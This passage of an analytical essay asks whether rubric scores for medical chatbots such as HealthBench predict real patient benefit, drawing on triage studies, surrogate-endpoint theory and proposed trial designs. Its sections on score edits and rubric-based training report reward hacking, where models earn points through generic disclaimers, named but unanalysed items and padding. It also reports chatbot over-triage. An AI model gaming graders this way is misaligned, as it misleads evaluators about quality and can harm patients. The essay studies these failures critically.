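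In another case, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, which don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test doesn't resemble real use. It forced the model to pick a lettered answer, banned clarifying questions and told the model to use only the information in the message. They ran the same 60 cases through six leading models and varied the format. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region.

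| Patient's message | Form of answer | Acceptable triage, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original structured text | One of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |

The under-triage rate for the same emergencies was 50% with free text and 17% with the other format. The effect reversed in a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, so neither format is simply fairer. In that experiment, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter and in 100% when they could write freely.

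Much of the 50% seems to come from converting free-text answers into lettered categories. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended care on the same day, but two language models scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Also, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report. For the father, such an answer might say that he should see a doctor today, or go straight to hospital if he is confused. His daughter would get the right advice only if she recognized the confusion instead of still thinking he was tired.

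The retest gives good reason to doubt that 52% is a general failure rate. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, and it can't show what a patient would do after reading a conditional answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues treat such answers as normal for a chatbot whose users are expected to reply. That is reasonable, but participants in the Oxford study often didn't give the model the information it needed, so advice that depends on another message will sometimes fail.

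Newer models differ clearly on this kind of test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These differences could matter a great deal to patients who followed the advice, but no patients took part in the study.

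### Unsafe answers to ordinary questions

Most health questions are much vaguer than a triage case. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected 222 questions like those people type into a search engine, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" They put each question to four public chatbots in late 2024. Physicians judged each answer acceptable or problematic and rated it from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written it. An answer counted as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm a patient.

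| Chatbot | Average rating | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.02 | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.81 | 27.5% | between 5.0% and 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.75 | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 (mostly 3.1) | 3.38 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The average rating predicts the share of problematic answers well, and the four chatbots rank in the same order on both measures. It predicts unsafe answers less well. Physicians rated GPT-4o significantly higher than Llama, but the two gave unsafe advice equally often. A buyer who chose GPT-4o over Llama for its higher average would have got better answers overall, but no visible reduction in unsafe ones. With only four chatbots, this could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the fact that rare errors barely affect an average.

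Whether an answer causes harm often depends on who reads it. Several chatbots suggested giving water to a constipated or congested child, which is fine for a five-year-old but can kill a young baby. The chatbots almost never asked the child's age, and failing to ask for such details was the most common problem in the study. Draelos and colleagues also criticize HealthBench for penalizing only the unsafe advice that its physicians thought to list.

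The unsafe rates are probably higher than the rates of actual harm. The advice about water wouldn't harm a five-year-old, and many parents of newborns would know to ignore it. Each question also had only one physician reviewer, and physicians disagree considerably about such judgements. Draelos and colleagues estimate that a 5% rate would mean more than 2 million unsafe answers a month in the United States, but nobody knows how many people acted on such answers.

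### A rubric gain alongside a change in live use

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) provides the clearest case of a rubric score and a measure from real use improving together. It compared GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had released to free users in May, with GPT-5.3 Instant from March. The newer model scored substantially higher on a combination of health tests that included HealthBench Professional.

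OpenAI also had physicians write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the older models' and the physicians' answers on every quality they assessed, including accuracy and helpfulness for health decisions. They also found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context, the most damaging weaknesses in the studies of late-2024 models.

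But the physicians judged only written answers, even when rating "helpfulness for health decisions", and nobody observed a patient making a decision. Physicians in the same network also help OpenAI define a good answer, so the reviewers might favour a model shaped around their colleagues' preferences.

The live measure comes from automated monitors that flag possible factual problems in ChatGPT's health responses. Over two months, the share of responses with at least one flag fell by 71%. OpenAI says the comparison draws on billions of health messages a week, so chance can't explain the fall. This evidence is valuable because it covers what people really ask, including the vague and incomplete messages that benchmarks tend to leave out.

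All of these figures are self-reported. OpenAI gives only the relative fall, so the rate could have dropped from 10% of responses to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. It doesn't say how often the monitors are wrong or whether they changed during the two months. The questions people asked and other parts of ChatGPT could also have changed, so the new model may not account for the whole fall.

The monitors also check for factual problems, but an answer can be dangerous without containing any. Reply B to the confused father's daughter is factually correct, yet it would keep him at home. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions of this kind. A drop in false statements is good for patients, but missed emergencies might not drop with it.

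OpenAI has published only this one comparison between two models, in an announcement of an improved product. Both measures could have improved simply because the newer model is more capable, and OpenAI has published no figures for releases where the rubric score rose only slightly or fell.

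## Which rewarded behaviours plausibly help patients, and which mainly please graders?

To judge whether a gain on HealthBench is likely to help patients, we need to know which behaviours produced it. One model could gain five points by telling more people with an emergency to go to hospital, which would probably save someone's life eventually. Another could gain the same five points by adding a line about seeing a doctor to every reply, which might make no difference to patients.

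### How to sort the behaviours

Three questions help to sort a rewarded behaviour:

- Is there a causal path from the behaviour to something that happens to a patient?
- Is there evidence for that path outside the rubric, such as a trial or a study of real users?
- Can a model earn the points without the substance?

In the invented rubric for the confused father, a reply earns 5 points for asking how long he has been ill. A model can earn these points with one stock sentence, but the answer wouldn't change the advice, because he needs to go to hospital whether he fell ill yesterday or last week. If the daughter hadn't mentioned the confusion, asking how he was behaving would be much more useful, because her answer could change the advice from giving fluids to seeking emergency care.

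A behaviour is probably helpful if there is a clear way for it to benefit the patient, some outside evidence supports it, and it is not very easy to fake. Some behaviours are helpful only under certain conditions, because they help one patient and harm another. A behaviour mainly pleases graders if a model can earn the points with words that are unlikely to improve anyone's decision.

The outside evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from doctors' advice, older symptom checkers and written cases, so it takes a good deal of judgement to decide which behaviours plausibly help patients and which mainly please graders.

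### What edits do to a score

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that a model can easily imitate some of these behaviours. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases, one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how the rubric score changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change in score, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that nobody requested | +22.7 |
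| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so its one-point rise roughly shows how much the score can move without a change in content. Naming an item without saying anything useful about it raised the score more than six times as much. Naming only the topic earned nothing, so the grader didn't credit all relevant-sounding words.

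The needless test and the deleted advice each changed the score less than the paraphrase did. If the effects are additive, removing an answer's most important recommendation and adding the name of a disease could raise its score by about six points.

Deleting the key advice lowers scores surprisingly little. In the 233-point rubric for the car accident, failing a 10-point criterion lowers the score by about 4 percentage points. The average loss of 0.9 suggests that either the grader often gave credit anyway, perhaps because another sentence hinted at the same advice, or many answers had never earned those points.

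Grouping the criteria fixed part of the problem. Naming an item no longer raised the score when the criteria were grouped with their wording unchanged, and a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points when the groups were rewritten with failure clauses. But deleting the key advice lowered the score by at most 2.2 points under every scoring method the researchers tried on medical answers.

These were RubricHub's machine-generated rubrics, so nobody should read the 7.3 points as a property of HealthBench, whose rubrics may be harder to fool.

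### Emergency referrals

Emergency referral is the rewarded behaviour that most plausibly helps patients. Telling a daughter to take her father to hospital now can get him treated hours sooner. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of triage methods, warns that under-triage may delay the recognition of serious illness and contribute to preventable deaths.

Putting the referral first may also help patients remember it. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* (Selic, Svab and colleagues, 2011) cites research showing that patients remember information better if it comes at the start of a consultation or seems important to them. That research concerned conversations with doctors, but the same may well be true of written replies.

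Even a clear referral helps only if the person goes. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four studies of triage tools that real patients had used. In one study, 53% of the people the tool classified as emergencies had not visited an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have been right to ignore a false alarm. All four tools followed fixed rules, so people might respond differently to a language model that explains its reasons.

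A model can also earn these points just by being more cautious. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people who write to a model have an emergency. A more cautious version might catch all 10 instead of 9, but also send 300 people without an emergency to hospital instead of 50. That is 250 needless visits for one more emergency caught. This trade might be acceptable at a quiet hospital, but according to the triage review, over-triage worsens crowding, which harms other patients.

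*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* found a mild form of this trade-off when it compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the UK's NHS 111 online symptom checker. Both chatbots recognized all five emergencies in the test, while the symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure. But both chatbots overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection, which the symptom checker rated correctly.

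A chatbot can get better at recognizing emergencies without becoming more cautious in general. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer chatbots on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases and over-triaged in 5.3% of its responses, while Grok 4.1 missed the most and over-triaged in 7.3%. ChatGPT-5.5 recognized all the warning signs in 88% of its high-risk responses, compared with 68% for Grok. A gain on referral criteria is much more convincing if over-referral stays flat, as it roughly did here.

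### Asking the patient for a missing fact

HealthBench calls this behaviour context-seeking. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes it as noticing that key information is missing and seeking the most informative context. The studies by Bean and colleagues and Draelos and colleagues showed that people often leave such information out and that chatbots often fail to ask for it.

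The right information can change the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 24-year-old with a three-day sore throat who could safely stay at home. When the message contained only his symptoms, 13 of 16 responses recommended seeing a doctor. When it also included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, all 16 correctly recommended staying at home.

Few people at home have a strep test result, so a model needs to ask for something the user can find out, such as a baby's age.

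Models can also learn to ask more questions without learning which ones to ask. In *Health-SCORE*, GPT-5's score for context awareness on HealthBench rose from 0.23 to 0.50 between two ways of running the model, while its completeness score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. This uneven gain may reflect a change in behaviour more than new medical knowledge. The change could still be very useful, but a model might also gain points by ending every reply with the same five questions, most of which wouldn't change anyone's treatment.

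Asking questions first can do harm in an emergency. If the daughter has already said that her father is confused, a reply that opens with questions about his diet delays the instruction she needs, which is to go to hospital. The model should give that instruction first and ask for details afterwards, if at all.

### Prompting a clinician for history or vital signs

A copilot can also ask a clinician for missing information. The clinician can often get it, since measuring blood pressure or oxygen takes a minute or two.

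Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each of their 30 scenarios in two versions, with and without findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Adding the findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. The benefit was largest for people who could safely stay at home, whose over-triage rate fell from 95.3% to 34.4%.

The emergencies showed no such benefit. ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 46.9% of responses without the findings and 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood but discounted this, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences". More information helps only if the model or clinician interprets it correctly.

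These results cover what happens once the findings are available, and a prompt doesn't guarantee that anyone collects them. A model can satisfy a criterion about vital signs by requesting every measurement missing from the notes. A busy clinician who keeps seeing the same request might type in a normal value to clear it, which would make the notes look better without changing the prescription.

Prompts to take a measurement are most likely to help when someone takes it and the result could change the plan. For example, if a child with a cough is breathing fast, the clinician may need to treat pneumonia instead of a cold.

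### Fitting advice to local resources

Advice can't help if the patient has no way to follow it. If the nearest hospital is three hours away and the family has no car, they need to know whom to call and what to do on the way. Recommending a scan that the local clinic doesn't have is similarly useless. Clinicians can also lose trust in a copilot whose advice doesn't fit their setting, as they did at Penda.

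Practical barriers should change an answer's advice on how to reach care, but not how urgently it recommends care. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks about lack of insurance, transport problems or work commitments to some of their cases, and found no significant effect on how urgently ChatGPT Health recommended care. This is mildly reassuring, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out an important effect.

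A model can appear to tailor its advice to the user's location by adding "if available in your area" to a generic answer or by mentioning the user's country. Worse, it might invent a clinic or phone number, or recommend a weaker drug because it wrongly assumes that a poor region has nothing better. Tailoring advice to the location is probably valuable when the model has correct information about local services, but this judgement rests mainly on reasoning and on what Penda's clinicians reported.

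### Completeness

*Medmarks* describes HealthBench's completeness criteria as covering all safety-relevant and necessary information. Completeness in that sense is worth having, since omissions caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM. But a model can also raise its completeness score by adding information the patient doesn't need.

Automated graders seem poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared language models' judgements of completeness with clinicians'. The models' AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66, and guessing gives 0.5. Clinicians considered 77% of the HealthBench responses incomplete, but without worked examples the models passed nearly all of them.

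When given examples or more detailed rubrics, the models flagged more answers as incomplete but were no better at identifying the answers that were actually incomplete. A criterion that requires one specific item is easier to grade.

Long advice also has a drawback for patients, who may forget some of it. Selic and colleagues followed 250 patients at one general practice in Slovenia, who each received one to four instructions. All of them could repeat everything within a minute of leaving the consultation, but after an average of about seven weeks, many had forgotten something.

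| Instructions received | Patients | Forgot at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 2 | 130 | 17% |
| 3 | 80 | 53% |
| 4 | 21 | 71% |

People with more instructions have more to forget, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. A study of video recordings for neurosurgery patients, *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication*, cites early work by Ley in which 81.8% of patients remembered everything after two statements and 3.0% after seven or more. If the chance of remembering each statement had stayed the same, the share who remembered all of seven statements would have been

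$$0.818^{7/2} \approx 0.50$$

or about half. The real figure is far lower, so extra statements may make the others harder to remember. Patients who received more advice may also have been sicker or more anxious, which could explain some of the difference.

*Communication and patient participation influencing patient recall of treatment discussions* reports that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what a medical visit covers. Forgetting started much later among the Slovenian patients, probably because each had only one health problem and very few instructions to remember.

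Chatbot users can reread a reply, so these figures exaggerate the memory problem. The recall studies also don't prove that shorter replies would lead to better decisions. Selic and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no research on whether giving patients less information improves recall.

Completeness therefore helps when the additions are necessary and the most important advice comes first. But adding unrequested material raised the score by 22.7 points, so a higher score may not mean that an answer meets these conditions. In the same experiment, that edit lowered the share of answers passing a check for useful, non-repetitive content by 25 percentage points.

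### Caveats and routine referrals

A model can easily add "Consult a healthcare professional before taking any action" to any medical answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted the criteria in its training rubrics by type and measured how often the model met each type before and after training with the strong grader. The rate for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any type, and on HealthBench it rose from 45.4% to 56.2%. The rubric-free judges' safety ratings barely changed in either case.

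This is fairly good evidence that a model can add many caveats without making its answers noticeably safer. But the judges were language models, and a caveat that a judge labels boilerplate could occasionally persuade someone to get help.

Specific caveats more plausibly help patients. A doctor who sends a child home may tell the parents how long the illness should last, which signs are dangerous and where to go if they appear. Clinicians call this safety-netting. *The safety netting behaviour of first contact clinicians* explains that a few children have a serious illness that at first looks much like the minor illness most others have, so advice about when to return in effect extends the consultation.

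Trials have tested safety-netting with real families. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 30 studies. Compared with usual care, paper-based advice lowered the odds of an antibiotic prescription by about a third and the odds of a return visit by about a quarter. If doctors normally prescribed antibiotics to 30% of these children, the advice would reduce that to about 22%. However, the evidence on prescribing was of very low certainty, and the trials differed greatly.

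In one trial in the review, antibiotic prescribing fell significantly when doctors used the advice leaflet, but not when they merely had access to it. The doctors who used it may have differed from those who didn't, so the leaflet might not explain the whole drop.

Fewer antibiotics and return visits are benefits, but safety-netting is mainly meant to catch serious illness in time. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* reports a lack of evidence on whether it makes patients safer. Withholding it in a trial might be unethical because many guidelines already recommend it. The doctors in these trials could also examine the child first, whereas a chatbot usually relies on the parent's description.

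Routine referrals can be wasteful even when they sound careful. In the studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, over-triage ranged from 8% to 29%. One study found that 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice, but this may represent only about six people, because just 10 of the 126 users it checked against a nurse's judgement were over-triaged. None of the four studies assessed whether the advice led to harm.

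In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 65% of ChatGPT Health's responses to people who could safely stay at home over-triaged them. It mostly recommended a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. Such a mistake usually wastes some of a person's time and money, but across millions of users, the extra appointments could make it harder for sicker people to see a doctor.

Needless tests pose a similar problem. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people with a certain headache have a dangerous disease, and a test gives a false alarm in 5% of people without it. Testing all 1,000 would produce about 50 false alarms and at most two correct diagnoses. Some of those 50 would then have riskier tests. If a rubric lists useful tests but doesn't penalise needless ones, its scores won't reflect this harm, as the editing experiment showed.

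### A reassuring tone

Calm language can help a frightened person take in advice. Selic and colleagues cite research in which patients remembered information best when they were moderately anxious. By that reasoning, reassurance could help a panicking parent but might make a parent who is already too calm less attentive.

One physician-written criterion for the message "My baby has a fever" requires the reply to recommend care with enough urgency without being overly alarmist. This is sensible, but a model can sound kind far more easily than it can work out how worried the user ought to be.

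Some of ChatGPT Health's most dangerous mistakes came with reassuring explanations. In the diabetic ketoacidosis case, its response described normal potassium and creatinine results as "reassuring" and advised against going straight to the emergency department. A friendlier tone would have left that advice just as dangerous and perhaps made it more persuasive.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to benefit. In the review by Burvenich and colleagues, videos and web-based lessons may have made parents more satisfied, but only paper advice reduced return visits, and it did not clearly improve satisfaction. When doctors gave paper advice and also asked parents about their worries, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were 89% higher than under usual care. Doctors may have prescribed to relieve those worries.

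Parents don't always want reassurance, either. *Short stay hospital admissions for an acutely unwell child* describes parents who were happier when doctors cautiously admitted their child, while professionals also wanted to reduce such admissions. A chatbot trained on what people like could become too reassuring or too quick to refer, depending on the audience.

### The behaviours in three groups

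Each placement below applies to the behaviour as described in its row. For example, referring someone with an emergency is a different behaviour from referring everyone, even if a grader gives both the same points.

| Group | Behaviour | What the placement rests on | Condition or main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably helpful | Telling someone with an emergency to go to hospital, in the first sentences | Mostly reasoning, with indirect evidence on recall | The person has to go, and needless referrals must not rise much |
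| Probably helpful | Asking the patient for a fact that would change the advice | Evidence from user studies and written cases, but not from patient outcomes | In a clear emergency, the referral comes before any question |
| Helpful under conditions | Giving specific warning signs and saying when to get help | Evidence from trials of doctors' advice, mostly of low certainty; reasoning for chatbots | Someone has first considered whether this is already an emergency |
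| Helpful under conditions | Prompting a clinician for history or vital signs | Mixed evidence from written cases, plus reasoning | The clinician collects the information and it could change the plan |
| Helpful under conditions | Fitting advice to local resources | Mostly reasoning, plus clinicians' reports | The local information is correct and the urgency stays the same |
| Helpful under conditions | Completeness | Evidence on dangerous omissions and on forgetting | The additions are necessary and the main advice comes first |
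| Helpful under conditions | Referring someone without an emergency to a doctor | Evidence that over-referral is common; mostly reasoning about its harm | An examination could realistically change the treatment |
| Mainly pleases graders | Generic disclaimers | Evidence from a training experiment with language-model judges | They make the answer longer and may hide useful warnings |
| Mainly pleases graders | Naming diseases or tests without analysis | Evidence that it earns points; reasoning that it rarely helps | It can cover for missing advice |
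| Mainly pleases graders | Reassurance that goes beyond the facts | Mostly reasoning, with examples from written cases | It can keep someone with an emergency at home |

We can use the same approach to break down a real score gain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the weight of each type of criterion on HealthBench and how much more often the trained model met it. On a version of the score that also gives credit for avoiding penalized behaviour, the model gained 6.5 points. Multiplying each type's weight by its change gives roughly the following breakdown:

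| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Approximate contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions topics, lists items or states specific facts | 48.9% | +4.5 points |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 18.6% | +2.0 points |
| Has a suitable style | 8.6% | +0.1 points |
| Is correct where the criterion requires a check | 7.8% | +0.4 points |
| Avoids specified mistakes or unwanted content | 14.7% | −0.7 points |

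Almost a third of the gain came from safety disclaimers, and the model became slightly worse at avoiding the mistakes that physicians had listed. A language model sorted the criteria into types and may have counted some important emergency referrals as disclaimers, so part of that third could be valuable. The 4.5 points for topics and facts are also hard to interpret, because they could include credit both for mentioning a treatment the patient needed and for naming a disease without explaining it.

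## What outcome data would settle the question?

Sorting rewarded behaviours by how plausibly they help patients is reasonable, but plausible measures have failed badly in medicine before. In one trial, heart drugs improved a surrogate endpoint, but more patients died. However, studies of doctors' exams have found that some scores predict complaints and deaths.

### Heart drugs that improved a surrogate

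After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs can suppress them, so doctors had good reason to hope that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by comparing the drugs with a placebo. It randomized only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the drugs improved the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, in every patient who took them.

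The researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so counting only those problems would have missed the harm.

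Extra heartbeats were a real warning sign, but the drugs also harmed patients in a way that counting extra beats didn't capture. Training on rubrics carries a similar risk, because it can add wrong claims that no criterion covers. We can't estimate how likely this is from the trial, because other surrogates, such as blood pressure, have predicted patient outcomes much better. But the trial does show that a good medical rationale and an improved score aren't enough to establish that patients benefit.

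### Exam scores that predicted complaints and deaths

The closest precedent for a test that worked comes from Canada. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who had taken a national clinical exam between 1993 and 1996. Regulators upheld 696 complaints over the doctors' first 2 to 12 years of practice, and 17% of the doctors had at least one upheld complaint.

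The doctors had also taken a written exam, so Tamblyn and colleagues could compare several kinds of test. The last column shows how much the complaint rate changed when a doctor's score was two standard deviations lower.

| Part of the exams | How examiners scored it | Reliability | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Observed consultations | 0.41 | +38% |
| History and physical examination | Checklists for each case | 0.66 | −2% |
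| Diagnosis and management after the consultation | Short written answers | 0.54 | +2% |
| Critical decisions | Written answers about the steps where errors matter most | 0.64 | +51% |
| Medical knowledge | Multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | +25% |

The changes of −2% and +2% are indistinguishable from zero. The checklists, the part most like a rubric, didn't predict even complaints about the quality of care. They were more reliable than the communication score, which did predict complaints, so a more reliable score doesn't necessarily predict outcomes better.

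Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the questions about critical decisions worked because their designers chose steps where doctors often make mistakes that affect patients. They recommend choosing checklist items the same way. For the confused father, such a test would give credit mainly for sending him to hospital, and little or none for the advice about food. This is a good reason to report the score on a rubric's most important criteria separately instead of relying on the total.

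The relationship was also nonlinear. Complaints rose as scores for critical decisions fell from 600 to 450, but didn't change systematically outside that range. If the same is true of rubric scores, a gain could matter a great deal for a weak model but hardly at all for a strong one.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, and more than half of these concerned a doctor's attitude or communication. Two American studies looked at deaths instead. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014) covered 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks or heart failure, with care provided by 2,525 doctors who had graduated from medical schools abroad. A licensing exam score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 4% lower risk of death. In 196,881 more recent stays for five conditions, *The Associations Between United States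 Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2023) found that the same difference in score was associated with 5.5% lower odds of death.

These differences are real but small. If 50 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, 5.5% lower odds would mean two or three fewer deaths. Both studies adjusted for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, but neither assigned patients to doctors at random, so the better scores may not explain all of the difference. USMLE's *New Study* (2023), a notice from the programme that runs the exam, presents the more recent result as additional support for the exam's validity.

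The exam studies make it plausible that a medical test can predict outcomes, and even multiple-choice questions had some predictive value. But these studies compared different doctors, whose scores mostly reflected years of broad medical training. Raising one model's score with rubric-based training is more like giving a patient a drug to suppress extra heartbeats, because the measure can improve without the outcome improving. Favourable results from the exam studies therefore don't carry over to rubric-based training.

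### How researchers validate a surrogate endpoint

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the statistician Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition. A measure is a valid surrogate if a test for a difference between treatments on that measure is also a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. For a simple version, let *Z* be the model that a clinician uses, *S* the rubric score of its advice and *Y* whether the patient's treatment fails. There are two main conditions:

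$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$$

The score must help predict the patient's outcome, and once we know the score, knowing which model was used must not improve the prediction. Prentice also excludes cases where a treatment changes the surrogate but the effects on risk cancel out, leaving the average risk unchanged.

If two models give similar patients advice that scores 0.60, but treatment fails in 2% of visits with one model and 3% with the other, the score doesn't capture something that affects outcomes. Perhaps one model writes answers that are too long for clinicians to read, or makes mistakes that the rubric doesn't list. Prentice gives the example of a cancer treatment whose life-threatening side effects can change survival without acting through the tumour.

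His definition also implies that no measure is a valid surrogate for every comparison. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which prevent heart disease in another way. Similarly, a rubric score could be valid for comparing general-purpose models from different companies but not for comparing one model before and after rubric-based training.

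These conditions are difficult to verify. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls them "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Researchers have to show that the choice of model has no remaining effect after they account for the score, and a single trial usually has too few patients for that. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* also describes this problem. If researchers find no significant remaining effect, the trial may have been too small to detect one.

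Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) took a more practical approach in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. They use many randomized trials and ask whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. For rubrics, each trial would compare two models. Let *α* be the difference in their rubric scores and *β* the difference in their patients' outcomes. Researchers then fit a line across the trials:

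$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If the points lie close to the line, *R²* is near 1, and the score gain in a new comparison predicts the change in outcome well. Suppose gains of 5, 10 and 20 points came with falls in treatment failure of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points. We could then expect a gain of 15 points to come with a fall of about 0.3 percentage points. If the falls were instead 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, all three new models would have helped, but the size of the gain would not have predicted how much.

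Patients could do better after higher-scoring advice even if the advice changed nothing, so a correlation between scores and outcomes isn't enough. For example, a model may score well on colds, from which people nearly always recover, and badly on confusing cases of sepsis, where patients are far more likely to die. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* makes the same point about cancer, where a patient's health at the start can influence the choice of treatment, the surrogate and the outcome, and concludes that validation requires randomized trials.

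### Why one successful tool can't validate the score

As the two invented clinics illustrated, a trial that compares one model with no tool can't test whether a higher score brings more benefit. It also can't add a point to the line across trials, because clinicians without a tool have no rubric score. The Nairobi trial has this limitation, and would have it even if its result were much more impressive.

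Clinical benefit may not be proportional to the rubric score, though people sometimes assume it is. If a model that scores 0.60 prevented six treatment failures per 1,000 patients, a model that scores 0.70 might not prevent seven. Most of the benefit could come from simple reminders that any recent model gives, in which case a better score would add almost nothing.

Medical regulators sometimes accept surrogates that haven't been fully validated. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes "validated" surrogates from those "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, which can support faster approval. Some later trials failed to confirm the expected survival benefit or contradicted it. A hospital could reasonably choose a model partly by its rubric score, as long as it treats the score as provisional and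 keeps checking patient outcomes.

### A trial that compares models

A decisive trial would give clinicians the same copilot with different models behind it. Three models would be enough to separate the main explanations:

| Model | Invented rubric score | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.45 | Starting point |
| Same model after rubric-based training | 0.60 | Tests whether a gain from training helps patients |
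| Stronger model without rubric-based training | 0.60 | Tests whether a gain from greater ability helps patients |

The rubric-trained model and the stronger model have the same rubric score by design. If their patients' outcomes differ, the score misses something that affects outcomes, so the comparison directly tests Prentice's main condition. Developers often improve a model's general ability and train it on rubrics at the same time, and without this comparison nobody could tell which change helped.

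Researchers would have to measure rubric scores with the same instructions and length limit that the models will have in the clinic. In the Nairobi trial, the copilot followed instructions based on Kenyan treatment guidelines and could write no more than 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). A model that scores well on HealthBench by writing very long answers might lose much of its advantage under that limit. Researchers would also have to keep the model versions fixed until the trial ends.

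A trial should randomize clinicians rather than patients. If the model changed from one patient to the next, a clinician could learn something from the better model and use it with all their patients. Bad advice from the weaker model might also make the clinician ignore good advice from the stronger one. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians for a similar reason and used login accounts to control who could see the copilot.

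Their trial also shows how to measure outcomes without bias. The research assistants who phoned patients didn't know which group a patient was in. Two physicians then reviewed each possible treatment failure from a summary that left out the clinician's group, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. The clinicians knew whether they had the copilot. In a comparison of models, they could also be kept unaware of their group because every screen would look alike, although they might recognize the model from the length or style of its answers.

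Researchers could easily record other scores for each model, such as its exam accuracy, its score on HealthBench's consensus criteria and the length of its answers. They could then test whether the rubric score improves predictions based on these simpler measures. Tamblyn and colleagues ran a similar test for doctors and found that the communication score still improved the prediction of complaints after they accounted for critical decisions. Three models are far too few for this analysis, but the data would become useful once several trials could be combined.

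### How many patients would the trial need?

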